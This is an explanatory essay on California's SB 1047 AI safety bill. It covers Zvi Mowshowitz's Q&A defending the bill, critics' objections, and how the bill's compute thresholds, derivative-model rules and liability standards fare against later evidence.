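# Zvi Mowshowitz's "Q&amp;A on Proposed SB 1047" and the dispute over California's AI safety bill

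## The bill, its critics and Mowshowitz's defence in May 2024

California State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 on 7 February 2024 to regulate the most powerful artificial intelligence models. He wanted the few companies able to build such models to test them, guard them against theft and plan for emergencies, so that nobody could use one to make a biological weapon or bring down a power grid, for example. The legislature passed an amended version, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

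Senator Scott Wiener had introduced an earlier version of the idea in 2023 as SB 294, a framework bill. According to his office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, it would have required AI labs to test their most advanced models and tell the state how they planned to respond to any risks they found. The advocacy groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California sponsored its successor, SB 1047. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in machine learning, endorsed SB 1047 in his office's announcement, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*.

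For almost three months the bill drew little attention. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for the first hearing, listed one trade group, the Chamber of Progress, and a coalition of industry associations as opponents. Two committees then approved the bill by 9–0 and 11–0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024). In the last week of April, many objections suddenly appeared on Twitter and Substack, partly because of a claim, probably false, that the legislature had fast-tracked the bill.

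Zvi Mowshowitz writes *Don't Worry About the Vase*, a newsletter that covers AI news each week at length and in detail. He thinks advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival, and he had already defended the bill in February. On 2 May he published "Q&A on Proposed SB 1047", for which he gathered every objection he could find, including ones he had asked people to send. He checked each objection against the bill's text and, where he thought the critics had a point, suggested amendments. The magazine *Asterisk* published a condensed version, *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*, the same month. Both pieces are based on the bill's 16 April text, which Wiener had amended again on 30 April.

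### What a developer had to do

Mowshowitz laid out the duties as a flow chart. Filled in from the 16 April text, the California Senate's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), it runs like this:

1. Is the model covered? A covered model was one that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, or one that its developer could expect to perform about as well. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total measures how much computing power the training used.) A developer whose model fell short on both counts had no duties at all.
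2. Is it a derivative model, meaning a copy, modification or fine-tuned version of an existing one? Then the duties stayed with the original developer.
3. Does it qualify for a limited duty exemption? This was a certification that the developer could reasonably rule out any hazardous capability: the ability to enable mass-casualty weapons, certain kinds of damage of $500 million or more, or comparably severe threats. A model also qualified if it was plainly no more capable than an existing model that was harmless or already exempt. The exemption lifted most of what follows.
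4. Without an exemption, the developer had work to do before training began. It had to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that anyone needs in order to run a copy) against even the most sophisticated hackers, and be able to shut the model down. It had to follow official guidance and industry best practice. And it had to write a safety and security protocol that gave "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence, that the model would have no hazardous capability or that safeguards would keep anyone from doing catastrophic harm with it. The protocol had to describe the tests closely enough for outsiders to repeat them, and to allow for experts deliberately fine-tuning the model to bring out its worst abilities.
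5. After training, the developer ran those tests. If the results were good enough, it could claim the exemption at this point instead.
6. To release a model that still had no exemption, the developer needed reasonable safeguards against anyone using it, or a derivative of it, to cause a critical harm (the bill's term for the catastrophe itself, as opposed to the capability). It also had to make the model's actions traceable as far as reasonably possible.
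7. From then on, a senior officer certified compliance every year, and the company had 72 hours to report a safety incident such as the theft of the weights.

The reports and certificates would go to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. Operators of very large computing clusters would also have some duties, chiefly to record the identity of any customer who rented enough capacity to train a covered model. The bill proposed a public research cluster called CalCompute but allocated no money for it.

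The flow chart simplifies a few points. Mowshowitz told people who build on someone else's model that they need do nothing. They owed the state nothing, but at step 6 the original developer also had to set "reasonable requirements" for them, so some would have found new conditions in their licences. In his summary, a developer who claimed an exemption in good faith and turned out to be wrong had 30 days to report the mistake. In the bill, those 30 days ran from the end of training, so the deadline would already have passed for a developer who discovered the problem a year later.

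The biggest omission is the rule that a developer could not start training a model if there remained an "unreasonable risk" that a person, or the model itself, could use its hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten* and supported the bill after reading Mowshowitz, thought this clause made less sense than the rest. He wrote in *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* (2024) that a company can test a model once it exists, but the clause seemed to require it to know the results before training.

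That clause bears on an earlier dispute. In February the policy analyst Dean Ball had attacked the bill in *California's Effort to Strangle AI* (2024), arguing in part that it made developers apply the precautionary principle before they had trained anything. Mowshowitz replied in *On the Proposed California SB 1047* (2024) that he could see no such rule, since a developer who could not show safety in advance could train the model first and certify it later. Ball's *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz* (2024), also from the February exchange and so earlier than the Q&A, quoted the list of duties that begins "Before initiating training". Ball had the stronger case on timing, since much of the required work did come before training, but Mowshowitz was right that nobody had to prove a model safe before starting to train it. Neither paid much attention to the "unreasonable risk" clause, which sits somewhere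 between their two readings because it required no proof but did require the company to make a judgement in advance that it might later have to defend.

### The case against the bill

The most complete objection came from Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who wrote widely used training software and runs the research lab Answer.AI. *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, his personal submission to the bill's authors, treats a model as general-purpose software, like a word processor or a web browser, whose maker cannot ensure that no one ever does harm with it. Howard argues that if the law holds the makers of general tools responsible anyway, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams will make them. He concludes that the state should regulate uses, in places like healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure, not development.

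Howard also argued that the bill would make AI less safe. He said that more people find a model's faults when anyone can inspect it, and that nearly all academic research, including safety research, relies on open-source software. Concentrating development in a few large companies would make each a single point of failure. He expected fees, audits and legal bills to keep small firms out, and vague guidance to wear down volunteers who have no compliance department. Researchers would avoid promising work in case it triggered a provision, and some would leave the state. He wanted California to regulate uses of AI, support open-source development, encourage shared industry standards and bring more AI expertise into government. Eric Ries, who co-founded Answer.AI with Howard, had supported the bill in Wiener's February announcement.

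Ball's version of the general-tool argument is more concrete. He told GPT-4, in deliberately broken English, that he was the IT director of a wastewater plant and needed all the employees to reset their passwords. The model wrote a polished email, to which a hacker could have added a malicious link. Ball questioned how a developer could rule out helping with an attack on infrastructure without knowing how well that infrastructure is defended. He also questioned how it could do so for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, so that any user can strip out the safety training. In *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)*, a shorter statement he sent to the economics blog Marginal Revolution in April, he asked whether Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak would have bothered to found Apple if they had first had to guarantee that no one would use their computers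 for serious crimes.

Ball had written that the bill would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models". Mowshowitz answered that it affected no open model then in existence, and that most open models are derivatives. In his rebuttal, Ball conceded that he should have said *foundation* models, the large ones that others build on. He then made a stronger version of his argument, that in the years ahead the freedom to modify open models would be worth little if nobody could lawfully release new ones.

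Brian Chau, who directed an advocacy group called Alliance for the Future, and Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), objected on behalf of startups. *Impacts Analysis of California's SB 1047*, a collection by critics of the bill published by Context Fund, quotes Chau calling it the "most brazen attempt to hurt startups and open source yet" and Casado calling it "an attack on AI innovation". Chau argued that paperwork burdens new companies more than established ones, and that startups could not avoid the bill by training more efficiently, because it also covered models that merely performed as well as the big ones. Casado's colleague Anjney Midha said in an interview with a16z that most startups would have to move away, that large companies with many lawyers and lobbyists would shape the definitions to suit themselves, and that academics and open-source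 researchers would be left with nothing.

Casado had money at stake and has been frank about it. In December 2024 he said that investors should have a voice in such debates but should not lead them (Fortune, 2024), though he had been leading the debate over SB 1047.

### What the text settles

Some of the April objections were wrong about the bill. Mowshowitz listed among the biggest misconceptions the idea that nobody could train a model without first obtaining a limited duty exemption. Under the 16 April text, a developer of a covered model "may" determine whether it qualifies, or can carry out the safety duties instead. The exemption is not relevant to developers of other models. Mowshowitz called this belief a hallucination, which is somewhat unfair to people who had read an earlier draft. The bill as introduced, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial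 Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), used "shall" instead, so every developer of a new covered model had to assess whether it could make what was then called a positive safety determination. That assessment was compulsory until two weeks before the outcry, although a developer who answered no could still go ahead under the other rules.

The bill also did not require any agency to approve a model before release. Developers wrote their own protocols, ran their own tests and submitted the paperwork, and they did not have to wait for a reply. Only the state's Attorney General could take a developer to court. The Frontier Model Division had no "police powers", although Chau's group had warned that it would. Still, Mowshowitz understated the Division's role when he listed its tasks (guidance, incident reports, certificates and so on) and added "That's all." Developers without an exemption had to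 implement its guidance, and their protocols had to meet any further criteria in that guidance. The Judiciary Committee called the Division "a state entity to oversee the development of these models" in its summary. Mowshowitz acknowledged in the Q&A that open-ended guidance was a reasonable concern.

Mowshowitz was right that the bill clearly did not regulate professors. It placed no duties on a researcher who trained no covered model, and in 2024 no university was about to spend the $100 million or more that Wiener's office estimated for a training run of that size. Howard's other worry still applies, because researchers who depend on open models would lose something if companies stopped releasing them.

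### Where the two sides really differed

Mowshowitz regarded the bill as a good-faith attempt to address a hard problem. It would affect Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and perhaps Meta, all of which could afford to comply. Leading labs already did much of what it required. For example, OpenAI had tested whether GPT-4 could help with weapons or cyberattacks before releasing it. He found two drafting faults and wanted both fixed. The definition of a derivative model put no limit on how much further training a second company could do while the first still bore the legal risk, and the test for hazardous capability compared a model with the wrong alternative.

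Mowshowitz also conceded more to Ball than his tone suggests. He wrote that if models keep improving and nobody finds a way to stop users from removing the safeguards on open weights, the bill might eventually cap the capability of open models at some unknown level above GPT-4. Ball predicted nearly the same thing and considered it the bill's great drawback. Mowshowitz thought that a developer who cannot give reasonable assurance against a catastrophe should not release the weights, and that people who called this a ban on open models were admitting that such models could not be made safe. Whether the cap was a defect or the bill's purpose depends on how dangerous one expects the next few generations of models to be, and Ball said at the start of his rebuttal that the two of them disagreed profoundly about that.

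They also read statutes differently. Ball assumed that the state would, or at least could, enforce the bill more or less to the letter, as he said it does with nuclear power. Mowshowitz expected courts and officials to use common sense. He thought it was worth asking what a malicious government could do with a law, but he didn't treat the answer as a forecast. Ball had a good reply in February, which was that once enforcement depends on discretion, the outcome depends on who exercises it, and a young company can go bankrupt while the courts work out what a clause means. The Q&A responds mainly by proposing clearer wording, which seems right and also concedes part of Ball's point.

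Mowshowitz's sharpest complaint was that opponents proposed no other way to deal with catastrophic risk. "Their offer is nothing," he wrote. The complaint mostly holds against Howard, because a health regulator can police how hospitals use AI but can't stop someone who has downloaded a model to plan an attack, and punishment comes too late once someone has used a mass-casualty weapon. The complaint is unfair to Ball, who had argued for mandatory reporting by frontier developers and for safety standards in particular industries.

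John Pressman, another critic, wanted developers to weigh benefits against harms instead of applying a fixed threshold of harm, roughly as he understood the Federal Trade Commission to do. He argued that any technology that spreads widely enough will eventually contribute to great harm, because criminals will use it too, so such a threshold limits how much a technology can matter. Mowshowitz liked the principle but distrusted the FTC's approach, because a regulator that steps in afterwards cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. He sketched a version in which developers could choose to have the weighing done before a project began, but would still have to do all the safety testing.

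Others thought the bill required too little. The activist Guido Reichstadter wanted to shut down all corporate work on frontier AI, and Akash Wasil and Holly Elmore, who leaned the same way, complained that the bill was too weak. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, welcomed it as a first step, but argued in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (2024) that it did too little for public safety. He called for strict liability, which would make developers pay for the harm their models cause even if they had been careful. Mowshowitz had some sympathy with these critics. After first reading the bill in February, he wrote that anyone who wanted to ignore the law probably could.

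## Which models and developers the bill covered

The 16 April text had two tests for a covered model. The simpler was a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The other, the similar-performance clause, covered any model trained with enough computing power that one could reasonably expect it to match or beat a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in 2024. Performance was measured by the benchmarks, or standard tests, commonly used to compare leading models.

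When Mowshowitz wrote the Q&A, probably no model on the market met the definition. He placed the line somewhere between GPT-4 and its successor, and thought Meta's forthcoming open model, Llama-3 400B, might reach it. Meta released that model in July 2024 as Llama 3.1 405B and reported that training took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a little over a third of the threshold.

In the February version, a model also counted if it scored lower on the benchmarks but had similar "general capability". Ball asked in *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz* whether that meant general-purpose or just generally able to do some particular thing. The April text removed this criterion. It also removed the words "in 2024" from the compute threshold. According to a footnote in the State of California's analysis for the Judiciary Committee, they had been left there by mistake, and a reader could have taken them to mean that only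 models trained that year counted. The words now appeared only in the similar-performance clause, where they tied the level of performance to that year.

In the spring, Howard objected that the definition was too broad and could make criminals of well-meaning developers. By June he had concluded that it had a more basic fault and would cover almost no large models. Howard (2024) pointed out in *What policy makers need to know about AI* that the bill defined an AI model as something that infers "how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments". A base model, the product of the long first stage of training, only predicts missing words. The finished systems built on it do influence environments, but the base model generally accounts for more than 99% of the computation, so they add too little to reach the threshold themselves.

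This reading is strained because a predicted word is an output, and it can influence a great deal once someone connects the model to a computer. But Howard had found a drafting mistake. He later added a note that, according to the legislature's privacy committee, the wording was meant for AI systems, not models. The Judiciary Committee analysis supports this, as it quotes very similar language from the OECD's definition of an AI *system*.

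### Why expected performance counted

Training compute is an imperfect proxy for a model's capabilities. Developers can estimate it before training starts, but researchers keep finding ways to achieve the same capabilities with less compute. Without the similar-performance clause, a company could have trained a model as capable as any covered one using just under 10^26 FLOP and had no obligations under the bill.

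Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, called the clause anticompetitive. He thought it was meant to impose the same compliance costs on anyone who matched the big companies with a smaller model. Mowshowitz replied that the clause was meant to keep capable models safe, and that 10^26 FLOP was just the best available guess at where worrying capabilities begin. He accepted that regulation can protect incumbents and might do so here to some extent, but he expected compliance to cost little compared with training.

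Whatever the motive for the clause, Chilson was right that it took away a regulatory advantage an efficient newcomer would otherwise have had. Whether that is unfair depends on whether the newcomer's model is as dangerous as the incumbent's, which it presumably is if the two perform equally well.

Howard argued that the clause was too broad. Mowshowitz answered that good intentions can't decide whom a law applies to. He read the clause as calling for an overall judgement. He would have agreed with Howard if a high score on any one benchmark had been enough to trigger it, since a model can be good at one thing without being dangerous in general.

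Mowshowitz did want the wording clarified. Read very literally, the clause might have let a model no better than GPT-3.5 set the threshold for everyone else if a developer had wasted 10^26 FLOP training it. He thought no court would accept this, but he suggested stating that models would be compared with what one could reasonably have expected from that much compute, and specifying the date in 2024 that counted. The date matters because algorithms improve quickly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that they become about six times more efficient each year, in which case 10^26 FLOP would have produced a much better model in December 2024 than in January.

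### When smaller developers would come in

Mowshowitz said that small developers would not train a covered model "for years". Ball answered that computing power was getting cheaper and that designs, training methods and data were all improving. Open models as good as GPT-3.5 were already common in February 2024, and he saw no reason for the trend to stop at GPT-4. A reader of the Q&A made the same point, commenting that "it's not going to be 2024 forever."

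Mowshowitz and Ball also disagreed about which companies counted as small. Mowshowitz had named Mistral and Meta as companies that might have to worry, because both were trying to compete with the leaders. Ball objected that Mistral was less than a year old and almost certainly had fewer than 50 employees, and he wanted more companies like it to try to compete.

The two forecasts are largely compatible, because one concerns the most advanced models and the other concerns any fixed level of ability. CNAS, a Washington think tank, predicted in a single report both that rising costs might leave only a few companies at the frontier and that the cost of reaching any given level of capability would fall about a thousandfold in five years. The bill's compute threshold tracked the first trend, and its similar-performance clause the second.

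The clause would have widened quickly. At the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer could match the performance of a 10^26 FLOP training run with about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP a year later, and with about 2.8 × 10^24 after two years. Wiener's office put the price of a 10^26 FLOP run at $100 million, so the run two years later would cost less than $3 million even if hardware prices didn't fall. Trends like this are averages and may not hold, but even if the estimate is off by a good deal, a venture-backed startup could have come under the clause by 2026 or so.

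Mowshowitz wrote that by 2027 smaller models might perform like GPT-5, so the law would apply to many more companies, and perhaps none of them could honestly claim an exemption. He did not think this would make the law too broad, because training models with 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26 "does not change what they can do". If models at that level turned out to be harmless, he expected most developers to qualify for the limited duty exemption.

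That last step is weaker than Mowshowitz made it sound. Coverage depended on overall performance, but as he noted, a new model could qualify by comparison with an already exempt one only if it scored lower on *all* the relevant benchmarks. A startup whose model beat the older one at mathematics and lost everywhere else would not have qualified that way. It would have had to take on the full duties first and claim the exemption after training. A large company could do this easily, but it would be a noticeable burden for a firm that spent $3 million on training.

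Mowshowitz said he could already give reasonable assurance that GPT-4, Claude 3 and the public versions of Gemini lacked hazardous capabilities. The clause permanently set the threshold only somewhat above those models. If the best models of 2024 turned out to be harmless, California would keep requiring paperwork about harmless models from a growing number of companies until the law was amended.

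### Building on someone else's model

Most companies that work with AI start from a model that another company has trained. The April bill's duties applied only to what the legislature's digest, reproduced in *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), calls a "nonderivative covered model", so whether the bill covered these companies depended largely on how it defined "derivative". The definition was poor. It excluded "entirely independently trained" models, a phrase that Ball had puzzled over in February. He observed that someone who fine-tunes Llama trains it independently of Meta but does not end up with an independent model.

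Mowshowitz imagined a company called Acme that trains Llama-3 400B with a further 10^27 FLOP to produce Acme-5, a model as good as GPT-5. Under the April wording, Acme-5 was still a derivative of Llama, so Acme had no duties and Meta was responsible for a model it had neither built nor seen. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, pointed out that someone could do this to any open model, however harmless. Another critic, who posts as xlr8harder, thought it arguable that a developer could not even release untrained weights.

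Llama 3.1 405B's published training compute, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, fell short of the threshold, and the model probably did not meet the similar-performance clause either. In the example, Meta would then have had no duties because its model wasn't covered, and Acme would have had none because its model was a derivative. On a literal reading, a company could have put 26 times Llama's original compute into a new frontier model without anyone having to test it. Mowshowitz described the fault as both an injustice to Meta and a loophole for Acme, and the loophole looks like the bigger problem.

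He considered cut-offs of 10, 25 and 50% before recommending that a model stop being a derivative once the extra training exceeded 25% of the original compute or 10^26 FLOP, whichever was lower. The new developer would then take over responsibility from the old one. For Llama 3.1 405B, the limit would be 25%, or 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and Acme would have used about a hundred times that much. The 10^26 limit would apply only to models whose original training took more than 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

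A gap would remain if a company added 10^25 FLOP to Llama. The company would have made a new, non-derivative model with a total of 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, still below the compute threshold. Unless that model met the similar-performance clause, neither the company nor Meta would have any obligations under the bill. That is probably the right result, since neither would have trained a model of the size the bill targeted.

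Wiener announced a 25% rule in June. A later version of the bill added a $10 million cost test for fine-tuned models, according to ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. At the $100 million price for 10^26 FLOP, a quarter of Llama's training compute costs about $9.5 million, so the two tests set nearly the same threshold for a model of that size.

Nick Moran, another critic, objected that any such rule resembles a ban on selling blank books because of what a buyer might write in them. In his example, a developer carefully keeps chemistry and weapons out of a model's training, and someone else then fine-tunes it on chemical weapons manuals. Mowshowitz thought the original developer should be held responsible. If a very cheap fine-tune is enough, he argued, the developer has made the attacker's job far easier, whereas blank paper is available everywhere and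 nearly all the work of writing a book is in finding the words. He would accept the comparison if the fine-tune cost about as much as the original training.

Mowshowitz also thought one should ask whether the fine-tuned model helps the attacker substantially more than the manuals alone. This seems the right question, and for some models the answer would be no. But the original developer would have to answer it in advance, for every set of manuals anyone might try.

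In June, Howard gave the real example of Dolphin, a version of the Chinese model Qwen 2 72B that a group had fine-tuned for roughly 0.03% of Qwen's original training time. The original model's answers gave the Chinese government's position on Taiwan and denied that there were detention camps in Xinjiang, and Dolphin's answers contradicted the original's on both. Under a 25% rule, the Chinese developer would be responsible for Dolphin's behaviour, and for that of almost any other fine-tune, because changing how a model behaves takes so little training.

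The case is strong evidence that safety training on an open model doesn't last. It is weaker evidence that a small fine-tune can add a dangerous ability, since Qwen may well have learned the facts about Xinjiang from its original training data and then been trained not to repeat them. Mowshowitz had already told developers of open models to assume that a malicious user would remove the safeguards first. He and Howard agreed on the facts and differed only over whether the law should restrict the release of such models.

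Charles Foster raised the hardest case in reply to a similar proposal by Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. Developer A releases a safe model, Developer B releases an unsafe one, and Developer C combines the two with so little extra training that no limit on extra training would protect A. Mowshowitz admitted that he might not have thought of this. He relied on his other main amendment, which would have changed the comparison in the test for hazardous capability so that A was not at fault if C could have done just as well with another safe model. That amendment would protect A less if its model were harmless alone but better than any rival at the part of the job C needed, and Mowshowitz allowed that the bill might need another clause.

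### How the definition fares on later evidence

DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, can be compared with the bill's compute threshold because its developer published the necessary figures. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token (a token is a word or part of one). DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or a thirtieth of the threshold. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

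The similar-performance clause is harder to apply. In DeepSeek's own tests, DeepSeek-V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of the compute, and came close to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But outside estimates put the latter two models well below 10^26 FLOP, and no model publicly known in 2024 had clearly passed that figure. A court would have had to compare DeepSeek-V3 with a model that might not exist, and decide what the developer could "reasonably" have expected beforehand, when few people would have predicted such a result from so little compute. The bill probably would not have covered DeepSeek-V3, though this is uncertain.

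Mowshowitz's forecast held through 2024, and Ball also described the trend accurately. An open model had roughly caught up with the best closed ones, with a final training run that cost a few million dollars. The clause could have covered a successor that was only modestly better.

The number of models above the compute threshold is uncertain because companies seldom publish how much compute they use in training. Forecasters expected the number to grow quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) predicted that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP, the European Union's threshold, by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, concluded from its own projections that regulators would have to cope with many qualifying models or keep raising the threshold.

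In December 2026, however, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). He added that outsiders had usually overestimated the models' compute and that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capability. The total includes the later stages of training as well as the first, according to a clarification from Twitter that backslashN (2026) passed on in *backslashN's Shortform*.

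Mowshowitz had named Anthropic as one of three companies that the bill was bound to affect, but under the compute threshold alone, most of Anthropic's 2026 models would have been exempt. Meta's models would have been exempt too. Mowshowitz had presumed that Llama 4 would be covered, but by the same rule of thumb, each Llama 4 model that Meta released in 2025 took less than 10^25 FLOP to train.

This is the best argument for the clause he defended. A 2026 model that advanced the frontier outperforms any model that could have been trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024, so the clause would have covered it regardless of how much compute it used. Later drafts dropped the clause when they added a $100 million cost threshold. Dropping it made the bill simpler and spared small companies, but also tied the bill to compute, which was becoming a less reliable indicator of danger.

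Guesses by Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training compute, suggest that the most capable models at any given time still tend to be the ones that used the most compute. Replying to backslashN, he noted that Kaplan's statement covered most Claude models but not all of them, and guessed that the strongest, Mythos and Fable, had used more than 10^26 FLOP. He also reckoned that if Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it still takes about 10^26. He conceded that his earlier estimate for the Opus models had probably been several times too high. However, the amount of compute associated with a given level of danger changes over time, and a number written into a statute in 2024 cannot adjust to that change.

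*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper from the same month as the Q&A, recommends a modest role for compute thresholds. It argues that compute should be used to pick out models for notification and closer testing, that the tests should then help determine which precautions are necessary, and that regulators should update the threshold and add other measures. The April bill partly followed this approach by exempting models that passed their tests, but it had no means of updating the threshold.

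Whether the compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on what the regulator wants to watch. To cover only the leading companies, the regulator has to keep raising it, as Epoch AI suggested, or it will come to include dozens of ordinary models. If the concern is a particular capability, such as help with a biological weapon, the threshold has to keep falling, because each year that capability takes less compute. The similar-performance clause lowered the threshold automatically, which was right for a bill about catastrophic harm. But it held the performance level constant at 2024's state of the art, which nobody had shown to be dangerous.

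Kaplan was discussing one possible replacement, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Better methods improve loss, so a developer cannot use them to stay under the limit, as it can with a compute limit. But pretraining loss does not reflect what models learn in the later stage of reinforcement learning, including how to write code and solve scientific problems. Those abilities are among the most important to measure under a law on cyberattacks and weapons.

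## What developers would have been liable for

Once the bill covered a model, the developer's duties depended mostly on whether the model might have a hazardous capability. In its 16 April version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) listed four kinds of harm that such a capability could enable:

- (A) the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties;
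- (B) at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, in one incident or several related ones;
- (C) at least $500 million of damage by a model that acts autonomously in a way that would be a crime if a human did it;
- (D) other threats to public safety and security "of comparable severity".

Under the bill, a developer would not be liable if someone used its model to forge documents or harass a neighbour, because neither act would cause any of the four listed harms. This contradicts what Ben Golombek of the California Chamber of Commerce told a Senate committee on 23 April. He said developers would be liable for failing to block "any and all conceivably harmful uses" of a model, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024).

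### The $500 million line

Most of the dispute was about (D). Quintin Pope cited an FBI figure of about $12.5 billion in damage from online crime in 2023. If 5% of the criminals used whichever open model was best at the time, that model would play a part in $625 million of damage a year, above the $500 million threshold. Pope concluded that the bill could in effect ban any open model better than those already available, even if the new model made the attacks no worse.

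Mowshowitz replied that (B) required an attack on critical infrastructure and (C) required an autonomous crime, and that both would be unnecessary if $500 million of damage of any kind were enough for (D). He took (D) to mean something similarly acute, such as a very large riot. He thought many small incidents might add up to a comparable threat, but only if they caused billions of dollars of damage that would not otherwise have happened.

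A reader objected that the bill did not define "severity", so a court could decide that (D) covered worse harms with less than $500 million of damage and milder ones with more. That would give (B) and (C) a purpose and leave (D) with hardly any limit. Mowshowitz's reading is more natural, but it doesn't fully answer Pope's worry, because a model that became popular enough with criminals might eventually cause billions of dollars of damage. He proposed that the bill state that the harm had to be acute and concentrated, rather than the diffuse downside of something useful. In June the legislature added only the word "grave" to (D).

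Supporters of regulation disagreed about the $500 million figure. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called it "remarkably high" in comments that the California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted. The institute wanted to drop the figure for cyberattacks and autonomous crime, and to count property damage from weapons as well as casualties. It also pointed out that early tests can't reliably put a price on the damage. A test might show that a model helps an intruder get into a power company's network, but not whether the blackout would cost $400 million or $600 million. *thoughts on sb 1047*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, judged the bar for massive harm somewhat too low, though not a terrible choice.

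### Compared with what?

A harm counted only if it would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". This excluded Pope's example unless covered models were already making such attacks easier. It also meant developers were not responsible for information that anyone could get from a search engine, contrary to a claim spread by two prominent venture capitalists.

The bill compared what people could do with a developer's model to what they could do with no covered model at all. Mowshowitz explained why with two imaginary companies, Acme and Zenith, whose models are equally good at helping people attack infrastructure. If the test were whether criminals could have managed without Acme's model in particular, Acme would answer that they would have used Zenith's. Zenith would say the same about Acme's, and neither company would be liable.

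But the April wording could also cover models that had done nothing dangerous. If every office used covered models for email, hiring and payroll in a few years, a terrorist group would find its office work harder without them, and this would arguably make its attacks harder too. Mowshowitz did not expect a court to treat help with payroll as a hazardous capability, but he wanted the bill to rule that out. The amendment he had relied on in his answer to Charles Foster would have done so, because it would have compared the attacker's position with that of someone who had only the covered models known to be safe. Acme's and Zenith's models would then either both have a hazardous capability or both lack one.

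The California Legislature adopted nearly this rule in *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). As amended on 5 June, the bill did not treat a capability as hazardous if an attacker could have caused the same harm about as easily with models that qualified for a limited duty exemption.

The new rule was circular. A model qualified for an exemption if it had no hazardous capability, and whether it had one now depended on which other models qualified. If only Acme's and Zenith's models existed, a court could call both safe or both hazardous without contradicting itself. The order of release would usually resolve this, since the first model would have no exempt model to be compared with. More seriously, risk could increase gradually. If each new model made an attack only slightly easier than the last exempt one did, no single increase would be "significant", but ten of them together might be.

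The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as sent to the governor, excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It also excluded harms done with other software if the model had not materially contributed to that software's ability to cause them.

### Reasonable assurance and open models

The April text required a developer without an exemption to give reasonable assurance in its safety protocol, but did not define the term. Mowshowitz took its meaning from auditing, and for the details he quoted an explanation by the AI model Claude 3 Opus, which matched his own understanding. The test for the exemption sounds stricter, since the developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to one. The June text used reasonable assurance for both the protocol and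 the exemption, and added that it did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty".

Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, could not see how any developer could honestly give such an assurance, because nobody knew how to prevent jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training. She thought California would do better to drop the bill or ban training covered models outright.

Mowshowitz agreed with Taylor about jailbreaks. He proposed assuming that the safeguards would fail and having experts test a version of the model without them. If even that version gives little help with a biological weapon, jailbreaks don't matter for this purpose. The method works only while models are too weak to be dangerous, and Mowshowitz accepted that this might not last. Developers would then have to withhold their models or limit access to them, which he considered part of the bill's point.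 Taylor thought the standard was already impossible to meet, but Mowshowitz thought it would become impossible at about the right time, when models became dangerous.

Wiener described the standard more mildly. "We're not asking for perfection," he told the committee at the April hearing, adding that no one can reduce risk to zero.

Open-weight developers had a harder task because they could make little use of safeguards. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for suspicious requests, block users and fix weaknesses as it finds them, but none of this is possible once the weights are public. So in practice, the developer of an open model had to show that the model lacked the dangerous capability altogether, even after other people had modified it. The April text also prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained.

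### The shutdown duty

Some critics feared that developers of open models could never meet the bill's requirement that they be able to shut a model down. The April text defined a full shutdown as stopping the model and all its copies and derivatives on computers in the "custody, control, or possession of a person". Mowshowitz read this to mean only the developer's own computers and any it rented, reasoning that the drafters would not have mentioned custody if they had meant every copy in the world.

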